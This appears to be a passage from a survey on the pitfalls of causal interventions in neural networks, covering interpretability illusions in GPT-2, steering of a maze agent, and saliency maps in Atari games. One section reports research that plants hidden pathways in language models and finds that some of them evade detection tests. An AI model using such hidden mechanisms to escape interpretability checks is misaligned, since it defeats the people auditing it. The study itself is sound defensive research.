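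Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, on the name-copying task described earlier. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model should name Mary. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and the name movers in later layers use that signal to find the other name. The researchers looked for the signal in layer 8's MLP, which lies between the two groups of heads. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

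The layer computes 3,072 activations and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the running sum. Changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore vanish in the multiplication, so those dimensions are disconnected. The researchers chose a direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it makes the model answer as if the names had been in the other order.

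They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The table shows the percentage of this difference that each patch removed. A value above 100 percent means the model on average comes to prefer the wrong name, and a value below 0 means it becomes more confident in the right one.

| What the researchers patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
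| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the running sum after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running sum at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP layer removed almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole layer, which contains that direction, slightly increased it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminated most of its effect, although patching that part alone had no effect. In the running sum, by contrast, all three patches had similar effects. Every direction there is connected to something later in the model, so the researchers defined the disconnected part as whatever the three main name movers do not read.

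The 46.7 percent already comes from sentences with new names, places and templates, so testing on new data did not reveal the problem. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random matrices, they could find a direction with an even stronger effect, which shows that such a direction can exist in a layer that has learned nothing about names. They expect to find one in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating parts of a network.

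Researchers can make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing the weights of one MLP layer. Earlier work found that such edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, and the same mechanism may explain why. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a weight change is approximately equivalent to an edit along one direction of the layer's activations, and that in GPT2-XL the edit depends heavily on the disconnected part of that direction. This may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model, but it means that a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact.

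### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. In the three-unit network, 2 × unit 2 equals (unit 1 + unit 2) − (unit 1 − unit 2), so the output is also

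y = (unit 1 + unit 2) − (unit 1 − unit 2) + unit 3.

On natural inputs, y = x − x + x. When x = 1, patching the sum to 5 changes only the first term, so y becomes 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this reading, the sum carries the input, but another signal normally cancels it. The arithmetic fits both descriptions equally well.

Makelov and colleagues accept this for the three-unit network and consider it for GPT-2, where the MLP layer might contain two signals about the names that cancel. They think this is unlikely because strong signals should rarely cancel almost exactly, and because even random weights produce such directions. The second reason is better, since the counterweights in the previous section show that cancellation is not rare in general, though they usually cancel only part of a signal. Whether or not the layer contains two such signals, when the order of the names changes, the layer as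 a whole passes on almost nothing that helps the model choose between them.

Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part would lead a researcher to reject unit 3, the obviously right answer. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and unit 3's component along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shortened vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1 before they patch along it, which brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, which is a slip. The same procedure also gives 5 for the sum of units 1 and 2, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. The three-unit network therefore can't show whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP layer has up to 768 connected dimensions, so the test doesn't have this problem there.

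More broadly, they are right that a direction the network uses will often have a disconnected part, because natural activations also vary along disconnected directions. Having such a part indicates a problem only if the effect depends on it.

The two groups also disagree about how to measure the edit's effect. Wu and colleagues regard flipping 4.2 percent of answers as finding nothing. They note that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the logit difference without noticeably changing behavior. But GPT-2 usually starts much further from an even split. Its average logit difference of about 3.5 corresponds to odds of 33 to 1, and removing 46.7 percent of it leaves odds of roughly 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this reduction is substantial for one component, since three such components together would change the answer.

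The fact-editing evidence is weaker because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only make the model return the other prompt's answer and would probably not work for other facts.

The two groups mostly agree about GPT-2 itself. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching along a learned direction produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in the running sum after layer 8 and 4 percent of the time in the MLP layer. They conclude that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names.

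### Harmless and harmful departures from the natural range

In the three-unit network, the patch set unit 2 to 2, a value that no input produces. Rejecting every edit that leaves the natural range would rule out most experiments. Even patches that use natural values can leave that range, as in the coin agent. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that some such patches will do so unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the patched coordinates. If the natural states instead fill a disk of radius r, a patch can combine the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r). The result, (r, r), lies 1.41r from the center, outside the disk. In trained networks, they found that mean-difference patches, sparse autoencoders and DAS produced states that departed from the natural ones.

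A departure is harmless to many claims if it does not affect later layers. For example, if a later layer uses only the sign of a signal, setting the signal to 3 instead of its natural value of 1 has no effect on that layer. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, one that natural inputs do not activate, and so undermines the researcher's intended claim.

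They give an example in which four numbers (a, b, c, d) feed three units. Each unit is a ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network answers A if the sum of the units is positive and B otherwise. Class A inputs produce (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. Class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. To change the answer from B to A, a researcher adds the class A average minus the class B average, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

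The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 stay at 0, but unit 3 rises to 0.5 and the network outputs A. No natural input of either class activates unit 3. The second B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which activates only unit 1, at 0.25, just as the first A state does. The same steering vector therefore succeeds by a hidden route on the first input and by a normal route on the second. Measuring only the success rate, which would be 100 percent, would miss this difference.

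A hidden pathway can also change behavior later, when the context is different. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, which depends on unit 3 and a context signal. After the edit to the first B state, the network still answers A when the context signal is weak. When the signal is 0.9, it answers C, although that signal never produces C without the edit. Someone who tested the edit only with weak context signals would consider it safe.

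An edit that works by a route the agent does not use can undermine some claims but not others. If a researcher claims only that adding a vector makes an agent go left in the situations tested, the route doesn't matter. It does matter for a claim about how the agent normally decides to go left, and it may matter for a claim that the edit will work in other situations.

Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each edited state toward the average of natural states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the edited states more natural without making the edits less successful. But they stress that making edited states more natural doesn't guarantee that every hidden pathway stays inactive.

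### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful edits worked through a hidden pathway, so warning signs for such edits are hard to test. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between a singular and a plural verb or between "he" and "she".

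Each planted unit measures how far a later layer's input extends in some direction u and subtracts a threshold b:

a = ReLU(u · input − b).

Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u · input on any of their prompts, so the planted unit is exactly 0 on all of those prompts and the model answers as before. An edit that moves the layer beyond its usual range can activate the unit, which then pushes the output toward one answer. To test whether a successful edit depended on the planted units, Liu and Chen switched them off and checked whether the answer changed back. They did this for 1,405,500 edits in 928 configurations, which varied the model, the task, the place of the edit and the kind of pathway, and included some models without planted pathways for comparison.

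Three kinds of pathway can be detected in single neurons because they activate new neurons or drive existing ones outside their natural range. The fourth kind is harder to detect because it spreads its signal over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

A large distance between the edited state and the nearest natural states was a poor sign that an edit had succeeded through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for picking out these successes. These values are below chance, so edits that worked through planted pathways tended to be closer to the natural states than edits that worked through the model's own mechanism. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on either task. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit is often enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing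 the answer through the model's own mechanism takes a larger one.

Their alternative examines what happens after the edit. They record the range of each later MLP neuron during natural runs that end in the same answer, run the edited model again while forcing every neuron to stay within its range, and compute

(logit difference with the edit − logit difference with the neurons held in range) / typical natural logit difference.

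Here the logit difference is positive when it favors the answer the edit produced, and a negative result counts as 0. Suppose an edit produces a logit difference of 4, holding the neurons within their natural range reduces it to 1, and natural inputs typically produce 3. The score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so activity outside the natural range contributed as much to the logit difference as a typical natural input does.

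For pathways visible in single neurons, this score identified the wrong successes with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00. This result is partly by construction, because the score measures exactly the kind of activity that Liu and Chen planted, and they treat it as a sanity check. When every neuron stayed in range, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that first moves the activations toward similar natural combinations reached 0.73 to 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but was near chance on the pronoun task in Qwen and GPT-2. No published test reliably detects unnatural combinations of activations that are each in range.

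Liu and Chen also trained DAS in models that contained planted pathways. When the pathway was one of the three visible kinds, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes on the pronoun task drew more than half of their logit difference from it. For in-range pathways, the figure was 6 to 25 percent. On the verb task, the figure for visible pathways ranged from under 1 percent in one GPT-2 setting to 76 percent in one Qwen setting. A search will thus readily use a convenient hidden pathway, so a high success rate is little evidence of the normal mechanism. But Liu and Chen designed these pathways to have large effects, and the percentages don't show how often training creates anything similar.

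In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successful edits on the pronoun task that relied on visible planted pathways from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent. The success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty failed when the researchers barred the search from the directions that carry most of the genuine signal. At least 92 percent of the edits that still succeeded used planted pathways.

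### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen got reassuring results when they applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful patches, mean-difference edits and DAS edits scored above 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rounded to zero.

The exception came from a restricted search in Qwen. Liu and Chen excluded the direction that ordinary DAS had found, along with one or four of the main directions in which the activations vary, and trained DAS on the rest. On the verb task, about 30 percent of successes scored above 1 (49 of 154 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four). All of these cases came from edits at the last word of the prompt, where whole-state patches produced none. They involved neurons that are active on natural inputs, but the edit had pushed those neurons outside their usual range. Liu and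 Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody knows the true route in an unmodified model and later layers may compensate when the test holds neurons in range. In a similar search in Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction excluded, none of the 2,232 successes across three tasks scored above 1.

In a positive control using the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of the wrong successes that used visible pathways but at most 2.6 percent of those that used in-range pathways. The figure of 0.8 percent is therefore good evidence that ordinary edits on these tasks rarely depend on single neurons outside their range, but almost no evidence about unnatural combinations. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it can miss routes that run through attention.

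### How training makes an edit look stronger

A learned direction can overstate a site's importance even if it uses no hidden unit. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this to the fact that when a researcher splits an activation vector into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction.

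The rule holds exactly in the three-unit network. Patching along the sum of units 1 and 2 raises the output by 4, patching along their difference lowers it by 4, from 1 to −3, and patching both units in full leaves it unchanged. A search that rewards a larger output will therefore select the sum over the difference.

The same thing can happen at a site that the network does use. Suppose switching the input changes two activations by (1, 0), and the output is their sum. Patching both activations then raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between the change, (1, 0), and the direction the output depends on, (1, 1), raises it by 1.207. The extra 0.207 arises because this patch also raises the second activation by 0.354, which switching the input doesn't do. Patching along the perpendicular direction lowers the second activation by the same amount and changes the output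 by −0.207. If the output depends only on the second activation, patching both activations has no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction still raises the output by 0.5, which is the case Makelov and colleagues described.

The direction DAS finds depends on its training objective. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, keeps rewarding a higher probability of the target answer even after the edit matches the effect of changing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared it with a squared-error objective that rewards matching that effect exactly. They used 14 models and edited the last state before the output, where patching the whole state must have the same effect as changing the input. With cross-entropy, the median effect of DAS was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the effect of changing the input, depending on the model. With squared error and the same starting directions, DAS came within a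 median of 3.0 percent of the effect of changing the input. Only the objective differed, so most of the excess came from the objective rather than the network.

At 16,489 of 18,221 places deeper inside six small models, patching the direction learned by DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state. Each place was a region of the sentence at one layer, and DAS was trained with cross-entropy. In a movie review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09 of the total effect, while patching only the learned direction moved it by 0.86. Anyone who saw just the 0.86 would think that the verb's state at that layer nearly determined the answer.

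Much of this excess came through attention. Holding all later attention patterns at their original values removed 58 percent of the excess but only about 10 percent of the effect of whole-state patching. The learned directions had made later positions attend to the edited position more than a natural change would. Liu and Chen did not design their clamping test to detect such routes.

If editing a learned direction has a larger effect than editing the whole state, that does not prove that the model doesn't use the site. In GPT-2's residual stream, editing the learned direction removed 140.7 percent of the logit difference, and editing the whole state removed 123.6 percent. The direction was in the right place, but its effect was somewhat too large. In the MLP layer, the figures were 46.7 and −8 percent, so the claim that the model uses that site lacks support.

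### Comparing the edit with natural variation

A successful edit proves that activity at a site can produce the behavior. It supports a claim about the agent's normal mechanism only if natural variation at that site has a matching effect. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's procedure for making this comparison, the researcher measures the effect of the learned direction, then patches in the whole state at the same site from another natural input. Because a site may matter only in combination with others, the researcher also patches it together with one other region of the same layer and calculates how much the site adds. The comparison uses whichever of these two patching effects was larger on the training data.

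If the whole state has a clear effect, the ratio between its effect and the learned direction's shows how much the training exaggerated the effect. If the learned direction has an effect but the whole state has none, the effect is called off-route. The six small models had off-route effects at 4,300 places. The median off-route effect was 0.04 of the total effect, but one in ten was above about 0.43.

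The comparison can also miss a site that matters, because a whole-state patch, like an ablation, can have no effect there. Patching one other region as well helps if there are copies, but only if no more than two regions hold them. The off-route label therefore means that the claim about the normal mechanism lacks support, not that it is false. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) points out that even a proposed mechanism that fits every measurement at a single site can wrongly predict what happens when two attention heads change together.

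Changing an agent's environment is an easy way to catch some of these errors. If steering along a color direction turns the agent around but recoloring the coin never does, the steering shows that the network can respond to such a signal, but not that it responds to the coin's color. This check can't catch an error like the one in GPT-2's MLP layer. The order of the names does affect where the model attends to produce its answer, so changing the input confirms that the order matters, whether or not that layer is involved.

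## Why the two kinds of evidence give effects of different size

Changing an agent's environment and editing its network may both alter its behavior, but by different amounts. Some of the gap may be real, because the edit missed something the agent uses. The rest may come from how researchers measured the two effects. Both problems appear in one group's research on the behavior and activations of a small maze-solving agent.

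### An agent that sometimes goes for the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When it is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. The square where the two routes separate is called the decision square.

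The researchers first looked only at behavior, in 5,239 mazes with a decision square. They used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the decision square to the cheese. These predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time, with 38 percent fewer errors than always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese, which was right 71.4 percent of the time. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because the agent draws its actions at random from its action distribution and each maze contributed only one run.

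Repeating runs reduces this noise. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach colored shapes, then ran each agent 100 times with every pair of objects. For each agent, they gave every object one score, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of the pairs left out of the fit. This figure isn't comparable with the 82.4 percent, because that one concerns single runs. Neither can be compared with the size of an internal effect, because both measure how predictable the behavior is, not how much it changes when something moves.

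For the internal evidence, Mini and colleagues used a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. They inspected the channels and found eleven with positive values near the cheese wherever it was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze, where the cheese was either in the same place or somewhere else.

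| What the researchers measured | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes where the most likely action at the decision square changed (200 mazes) | 40% | 11% |
| Average change in action probabilities over all open squares (30 mazes) | 1.26% | 0.88% |
| The same average for eleven randomly chosen other channels | 0.54% | 0.60% |

The first two rows describe the same channels, but the effect looks large in one and tiny in the other. At most squares, the cheese and the corner lie in the same direction, so even a complete change of goal would not change the action. Including these squares shrinks the average effect, since the goals conflict at only a few squares. The edits may also have differed. The written procedure for the averages draws a new maze for each channel, so the eleven channels could have indicated eleven different places at once.

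The 11 percent suggests that the channels also carry some information about other things, such as walls, or that mixing activations from two mazes disturbs the network. The 40 percent is hard to judge because the experiment did not measure how often moving the real cheese to the same places changes the action at the decision square. Even a perfect edit would score well below 100 percent, since the action should not change when the route to the cheese's new position starts in the same direction.

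### Why real cheese attracts the agent more than an edit does

A second experiment did include real cheese. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and tried to direct the agent to each open square in turn by raising an activation at the matching point in a channel. They scored each attempt by the probabilities of the actions a₁, …, aₜ on the shortest path to the target:

score = (π(a₁) × π(a₂) × … × π(aₜ))^(1/t),

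where π(a) is the probability the agent assigns to an action when it is due. This is a geometric mean, so an agent that takes every correct step with probability 0.7 scores 0.7 on a path of any length.

On 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647 and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Small differences per step compound over a path. On a 20-step path, a score of 0.647 means that the agent walks straight to the target about once in 6,000 attempts (0.647²⁰), and 0.695 means about once in 1,400. These figures leave out attempts in which the agent hesitates for a step and then continues to the target, so the score doesn't show how often the agent arrives.

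The difference between 0.647 and 0.695 doesn't measure the contribution of the other ten channels either. The researchers raised the activation to 5.5 when they edited one channel, but only to 1.0 in each channel when they edited all eleven. The channels are also partly redundant, so a strong signal in one may produce much of the effect that all eleven could produce together.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they had not found, because real cheese has a larger effect than the edit. That is plausible, but the edit also differs from what real cheese produces in the network. Real cheese creates a pattern of values in each channel, while the edit sets one point per channel to a strength the researchers chose. The channel grid is also coarser than the maze, so a point on it does not correspond exactly to one square.

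A further patch could separate these explanations. At every step, the researcher would copy into the eleven channels the values they take in the same maze with real cheese on the target square. The gap then splits into two parts:

real cheese − hand-made edit = (real cheese − natural patch) + (natural patch − hand-made edit).

The first part of the gap mainly reflects information that reaches the output outside the eleven channels, and the second reflects the artificial values. Suppose real cheese scored 0.80 and the natural patch 0.78. Then only 0.02 of the 0.105 gap between real cheese and the eleven-channel edit would point to other channels carrying the information. Patching all 128 channels would serve as a positive control. The network has no memory, so that patch should reproduce the effect of real cheese exactly.

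A low score at a particular square doesn't necessarily count against the eleven channels. When Mini and colleagues took the channels' values from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the agent often ignored the signaled location and went to the corner, just as it often ignores real cheese that is far away. If an edit fails to draw the agent to a square where real cheese also fails to draw it, that failure is evidence that the edit is faithful.

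### Edits that work in only one direction

The same agent responds unevenly to steering. The cheese vector is the network's activations with the cheese present minus its activations with the cheese absent, both recorded with the agent at its starting square. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector greatly reduced the probability that the agent would head for the cheese from the decision square, but adding it had no effect.

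This looks like evidence both for and against the vector's importance, but the two edits are not equivalent. Let a be the activations with the cheese and a₀ those without it. At the starting square, subtracting the vector gives

a − (a − a₀) = a₀,

which is exactly the state the network has when there is no cheese. Adding it gives 2a − a₀, which need not match any maze. If a unit is 1 with cheese and 0 without, subtraction sets it to 0 and addition sets it to 2. Subtraction thus imitates a change that the environment could produce, while addition doesn't.

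The match is only approximate away from the starting square, because the researchers used the starting square's vector throughout. In two of the mazes they show, subtracting the vector still had the same effect on behavior as hiding the cheese, but in a third it did not.

A second vector had the opposite asymmetry. Mini and colleagues changed a maze so that the agent could reach a point closer to the top-right corner, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the changed maze's. Adding this vector drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Addition leads to a state that occurs naturally, in the changed maze. In both cases, only the edit that worked had a counterpart in the environment. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

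Another possible explanation is saturation, which means that a signal is already so strong that strengthening it makes no difference. If the agent already heads for the cheese with probability 0.98, no edit can raise that probability by more than 0.02. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the agent failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes in the behavioral study, so there was often room for an increase. The saturation may occur earlier, in a layer that registers whether there is cheese at a location but not how strong the signal is. That would fit the finding that raising one activation where there is no cheese can attract the agent, while strengthening the signal where there already is cheese does not.

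Adding a signal can be more effective than removing one. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained transformers on mazes written as lists of connections between cells. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that represent single connections, then switched these features on or off. Switching a feature on changed the model's route as intended more often than switching one off.

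In one of the two models Spies and colleagues studied, comparing the effects of switching features on and off is uninformative. Switching on worked in 35 percent of cases and switching off in none, but the mazes for the switching-off test contained an extra connection to remove, which made them longer than any maze in training, and the model could not solve mazes of that length. In the other model, the researchers still made two different kinds of edit, setting a feature to its highest observed value to switch it on and to zero to switch it off. After they switched a feature off, the coordinates of the two connected cells were still in the prompt, where later layers might have used them. Spies and colleagues leave open whether such asymmetries are general.

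Edits to a network's weights can also have one-sided effects. A task vector is the change in weights that training on a task produces. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), subtracting such a vector from a robot policy reduced success on its task to 0 percent, while success on a control task stayed at 100 percent. A random edit of the same size reduced success by only about 25 percent, so the complete failure after subtraction was not just general damage. Adding the same vector left success at 50 percent on the task and 90 percent on the control. Yet adding a single task vector to the base policy gave it the skill, with 95 percent success. The effect of adding a vector therefore depends on what the policy can already do, and a researcher can't infer it by reversing the sign of the subtraction result.

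### Effects on parts of an answer and on the whole

The size of an effect also depends on which outcome is measured. When the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solves a maze, it writes out the entire 30-by-30 grid with the path marked. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reports the effects, in percentage points, of setting one of the model's two internal states to zero at every step in 200 mazes.

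| Outcome | High-level state zeroed | Low-level state zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct symbols in the whole grid | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Correct symbols on the path | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| Path connects start and goal | −26.0 | −7.0 |
| Path is fully valid | −32.5 | −8.5 |

Most of the 900 symbols are walls and open cells that the model only has to copy from its input. A loss of 0.8 points is about seven more wrong symbols per maze on average. But one gap can make a path invalid, and the share of valid paths fell from 93.5 to 61.0 percent. Someone who measured only correct symbols would conclude that the high-level state barely matters in mazes, even though changing the maze changes the path.

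The size of the effect also depends on the type of edit. Zeroing the low-level state at a single step never lowered the share of valid paths by more than 4.5 points, while replacing it with the state from another maze lowered the share by 43 to 56 points from step 4 onward. The model may be able to rebuild missing information from the input at the next step, whereas a state from another maze supplies wrong information that the model has to overcome. A longer ablation does not always do more harm. Zeroing the high-level state only at the last step lowered the share by 38.5 points, compared with 32.5 for zeroing it at every step. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that in language models, too, the share of a model's behavior that a circuit (a subset of its parts) recovers varies with the ablation method.

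### Changed moves and lost games

In a game, an edit can change many moves without changing who wins. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained agents to play Go on a 7-by-7 board and grouped the activations of each agent's network into 64 clusters, which the paper calls concepts. A second policy then chose moves from the current concept alone. In 500 positions, Pravetz replaced the concept with each of five others, and the chosen move changed in 69.4 percent of the 2,500 cases.

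Pravetz also had the agent play a random legal move whenever a particular concept was active, and measured how often it won. The most common concept was active in 33.0 percent of positions, and random moves there lowered the win rate by only 9.4 points. For another concept, active in 15.4 percent of positions, they reduced it by 48.2 points. Relative to how often each concept was active, the loss was about eleven times as large for the rarer one. For most other concepts, the loss was under 5 points.

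These results are compatible. Replacing a concept tests whether the policy assigns different moves to different concepts, while playing at random tests whether the choice of move matters for winning in those positions, which depends on the game and the opponent as well as the network. Another of Pravetz's agents won 98 percent of its games even though its network assigned every position to the same concept, so this opponent was easy to exploit. Against a stronger opponent, random moves in the most common positions might lower the win rate much more.

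The win rates are also less precise than they appear. The paper gives a baseline win rate of 100 percent but reports that removing three of the concepts improved it, which is impossible if both results come from the same games.

### When one action changes the rest of the game

Measuring only one action can understate an effect, because each action changes the situations that follow. Suppose two agents each copy the other's previous move and both start with A. They will play A forever. If a researcher changes one agent's first move to B, the other agent copies it in the second round while the first agent returns to A, and both then switch moves every round. Changing one action raises the rate of switching from 0 to 100 percent without changing either agent's policy.

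Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, measured such effects both ways. Pairs of language models played ten rounds of games with two possible actions, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In some games, each agent could send a nonbinding message before every round. The researchers counted how often agents switched actions between rounds. Then, in games played with messages, they kept the history fixed, deleted only the other agent's latest message, and used the action probabilities to calculate how much switching to expect.

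| Model | Reduction in switching over whole games | Reduction due to the latest message, history fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 73.5 points | −0.75 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2 points | 12.94 points |

With Granite, the latest message had almost no immediate effect and, if anything, slightly increased switching, but allowing messages reduced switching from 91.7 percent to about 18 percent. Lorè and colleagues think the larger effect probably depends on earlier messages, the agent's own messages and the accumulated history. The fixed histories also came from games in which messages had already made play steadier, so deleting the latest one may have come too late to matter. The small effect is therefore a fair estimate of the latest message's influence at that point, but it is a poor guide to how communication affects the whole game.

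Internal edits can also affect an agent's choices both directly and by changing the history it responds to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Lorè and colleagues removed one direction from a late layer of Qwen each time it chose an action, and let the game continue from the altered choices. Switching rose from 6.0 to 70.0 percent. The model was usually confident in its choices, so the edit had not simply made it play at random. However, the researchers did not remove random directions for comparison, so the rise doesn't show that this direction is special. The rise also combines the direct effect with the effect of the changed history, and separating them would require a test on fixed histories.

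### Measuring the remaining gap

Before treating a difference in size as a conflict, a researcher should measure both effects in the same situations and on the same outcome. For the maze agent, the researcher would record the action distribution at the same decision squares twice, once after moving the real cheese and once after patching the channels with the values that the moved cheese produces. To compare whole episodes, the researcher would count how often the agent reaches the new location in two sets of runs, one with the cheese kept in its new place and the other with the patch renewed at every step.

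If moving the cheese still has the larger effect, the difference measures how much of the cheese's influence the proposed internal explanation fails to reproduce. Reports of this difference should state which outcome was measured, since a gap that is small per step can be large over a path. The explanation can be incomplete even when the average effects match. If moving the cheese changed the action in half of the mazes and the patch changed it in the other half, both effects would be 50 percent, but the patch would not have reproduced the agent's behavior in any maze.

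## What changing the environment can and cannot settle

Changing the environment is an experiment too, and it can go wrong in some of the same ways as editing activations. But researchers treat the effect of the environment change as the correct answer and the internal edit as an attempt to match it. When moving the cheese has a larger effect than patching eleven channels, for example, they look for the fault in the patch.

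### The tunnel in Breakout

Changing the environment can show that an explanation based on a network's sensitivities is wrong. In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, which disappear when the ball hits them. Trained agents are famous for opening a tunnel through the wall so that the ball reaches the top rows. A popular explanation is that they have learned to aim at tunnels. Some of the apparent support for this comes from saliency maps, which are heatmaps of how strongly the network's output depends on each part of the screen. One way to make a saliency map is to blur a small region, measure how much the scores of the possible actions change, and repeat this across the screen. In some frames, these maps highlight the tunnel, which seems to support the explanation.

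Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested whether the bright region follows the tunnel. They used a version of the game that lets a researcher change the state of play and then redraws the screen to match. They mirrored the brick wall, shifted it sideways by various distances, and in some tests moved the ball and paddle too. The bright region did not reliably follow the tunnel. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right, so it depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

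However, they measured only saliency and did not report whether the agent still sent the ball toward the moved tunnel. The experiment therefore removes one piece of evidence for the popular explanation, but it does not show that the agent never aims at tunnels.

Such checks were rare at the time. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found that 11 used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent focuses on, and 40 also explained its behavior. Only three came with further evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps.

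In a second game, Amidar, the agent walks through a network of passages and avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the agent's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The score's saliency over time was nearly the same under each change, but the agent's reward changed, usually because it died early. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (correlations of 0.04 to 0.27).

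They also tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach. In recorded play, distance and saliency had a correlation of −0.275 for one of the five enemies, which fits the impression. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was −0.028. Moving the other four had no clear effect on saliency either.

### Changing more than one thing

Atrey and colleagues sort changes to a game by what they alter.

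| Type of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Teleporting the agent |

Researchers in causal modeling call an intervention "fat-hand" when it is meant to test one feature but also changes others that matter. Suppose a researcher moves the coin from two squares on the agent's right to one square on its left, and the agent switches from stepping right to stepping left. This doesn't show that the agent responds to the coin's side, because the coin's distance changed too, and an agent that steps right for distant coins and left for near ones would also have switched. Moving the coin to two squares on the left would distinguish the two explanations, because only the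 side would change.

Distortions have a different weakness. The game never draws a blurred patch, so the network may respond to one in a way it never does during play. The same may be true of its response to an activation set outside the natural range.

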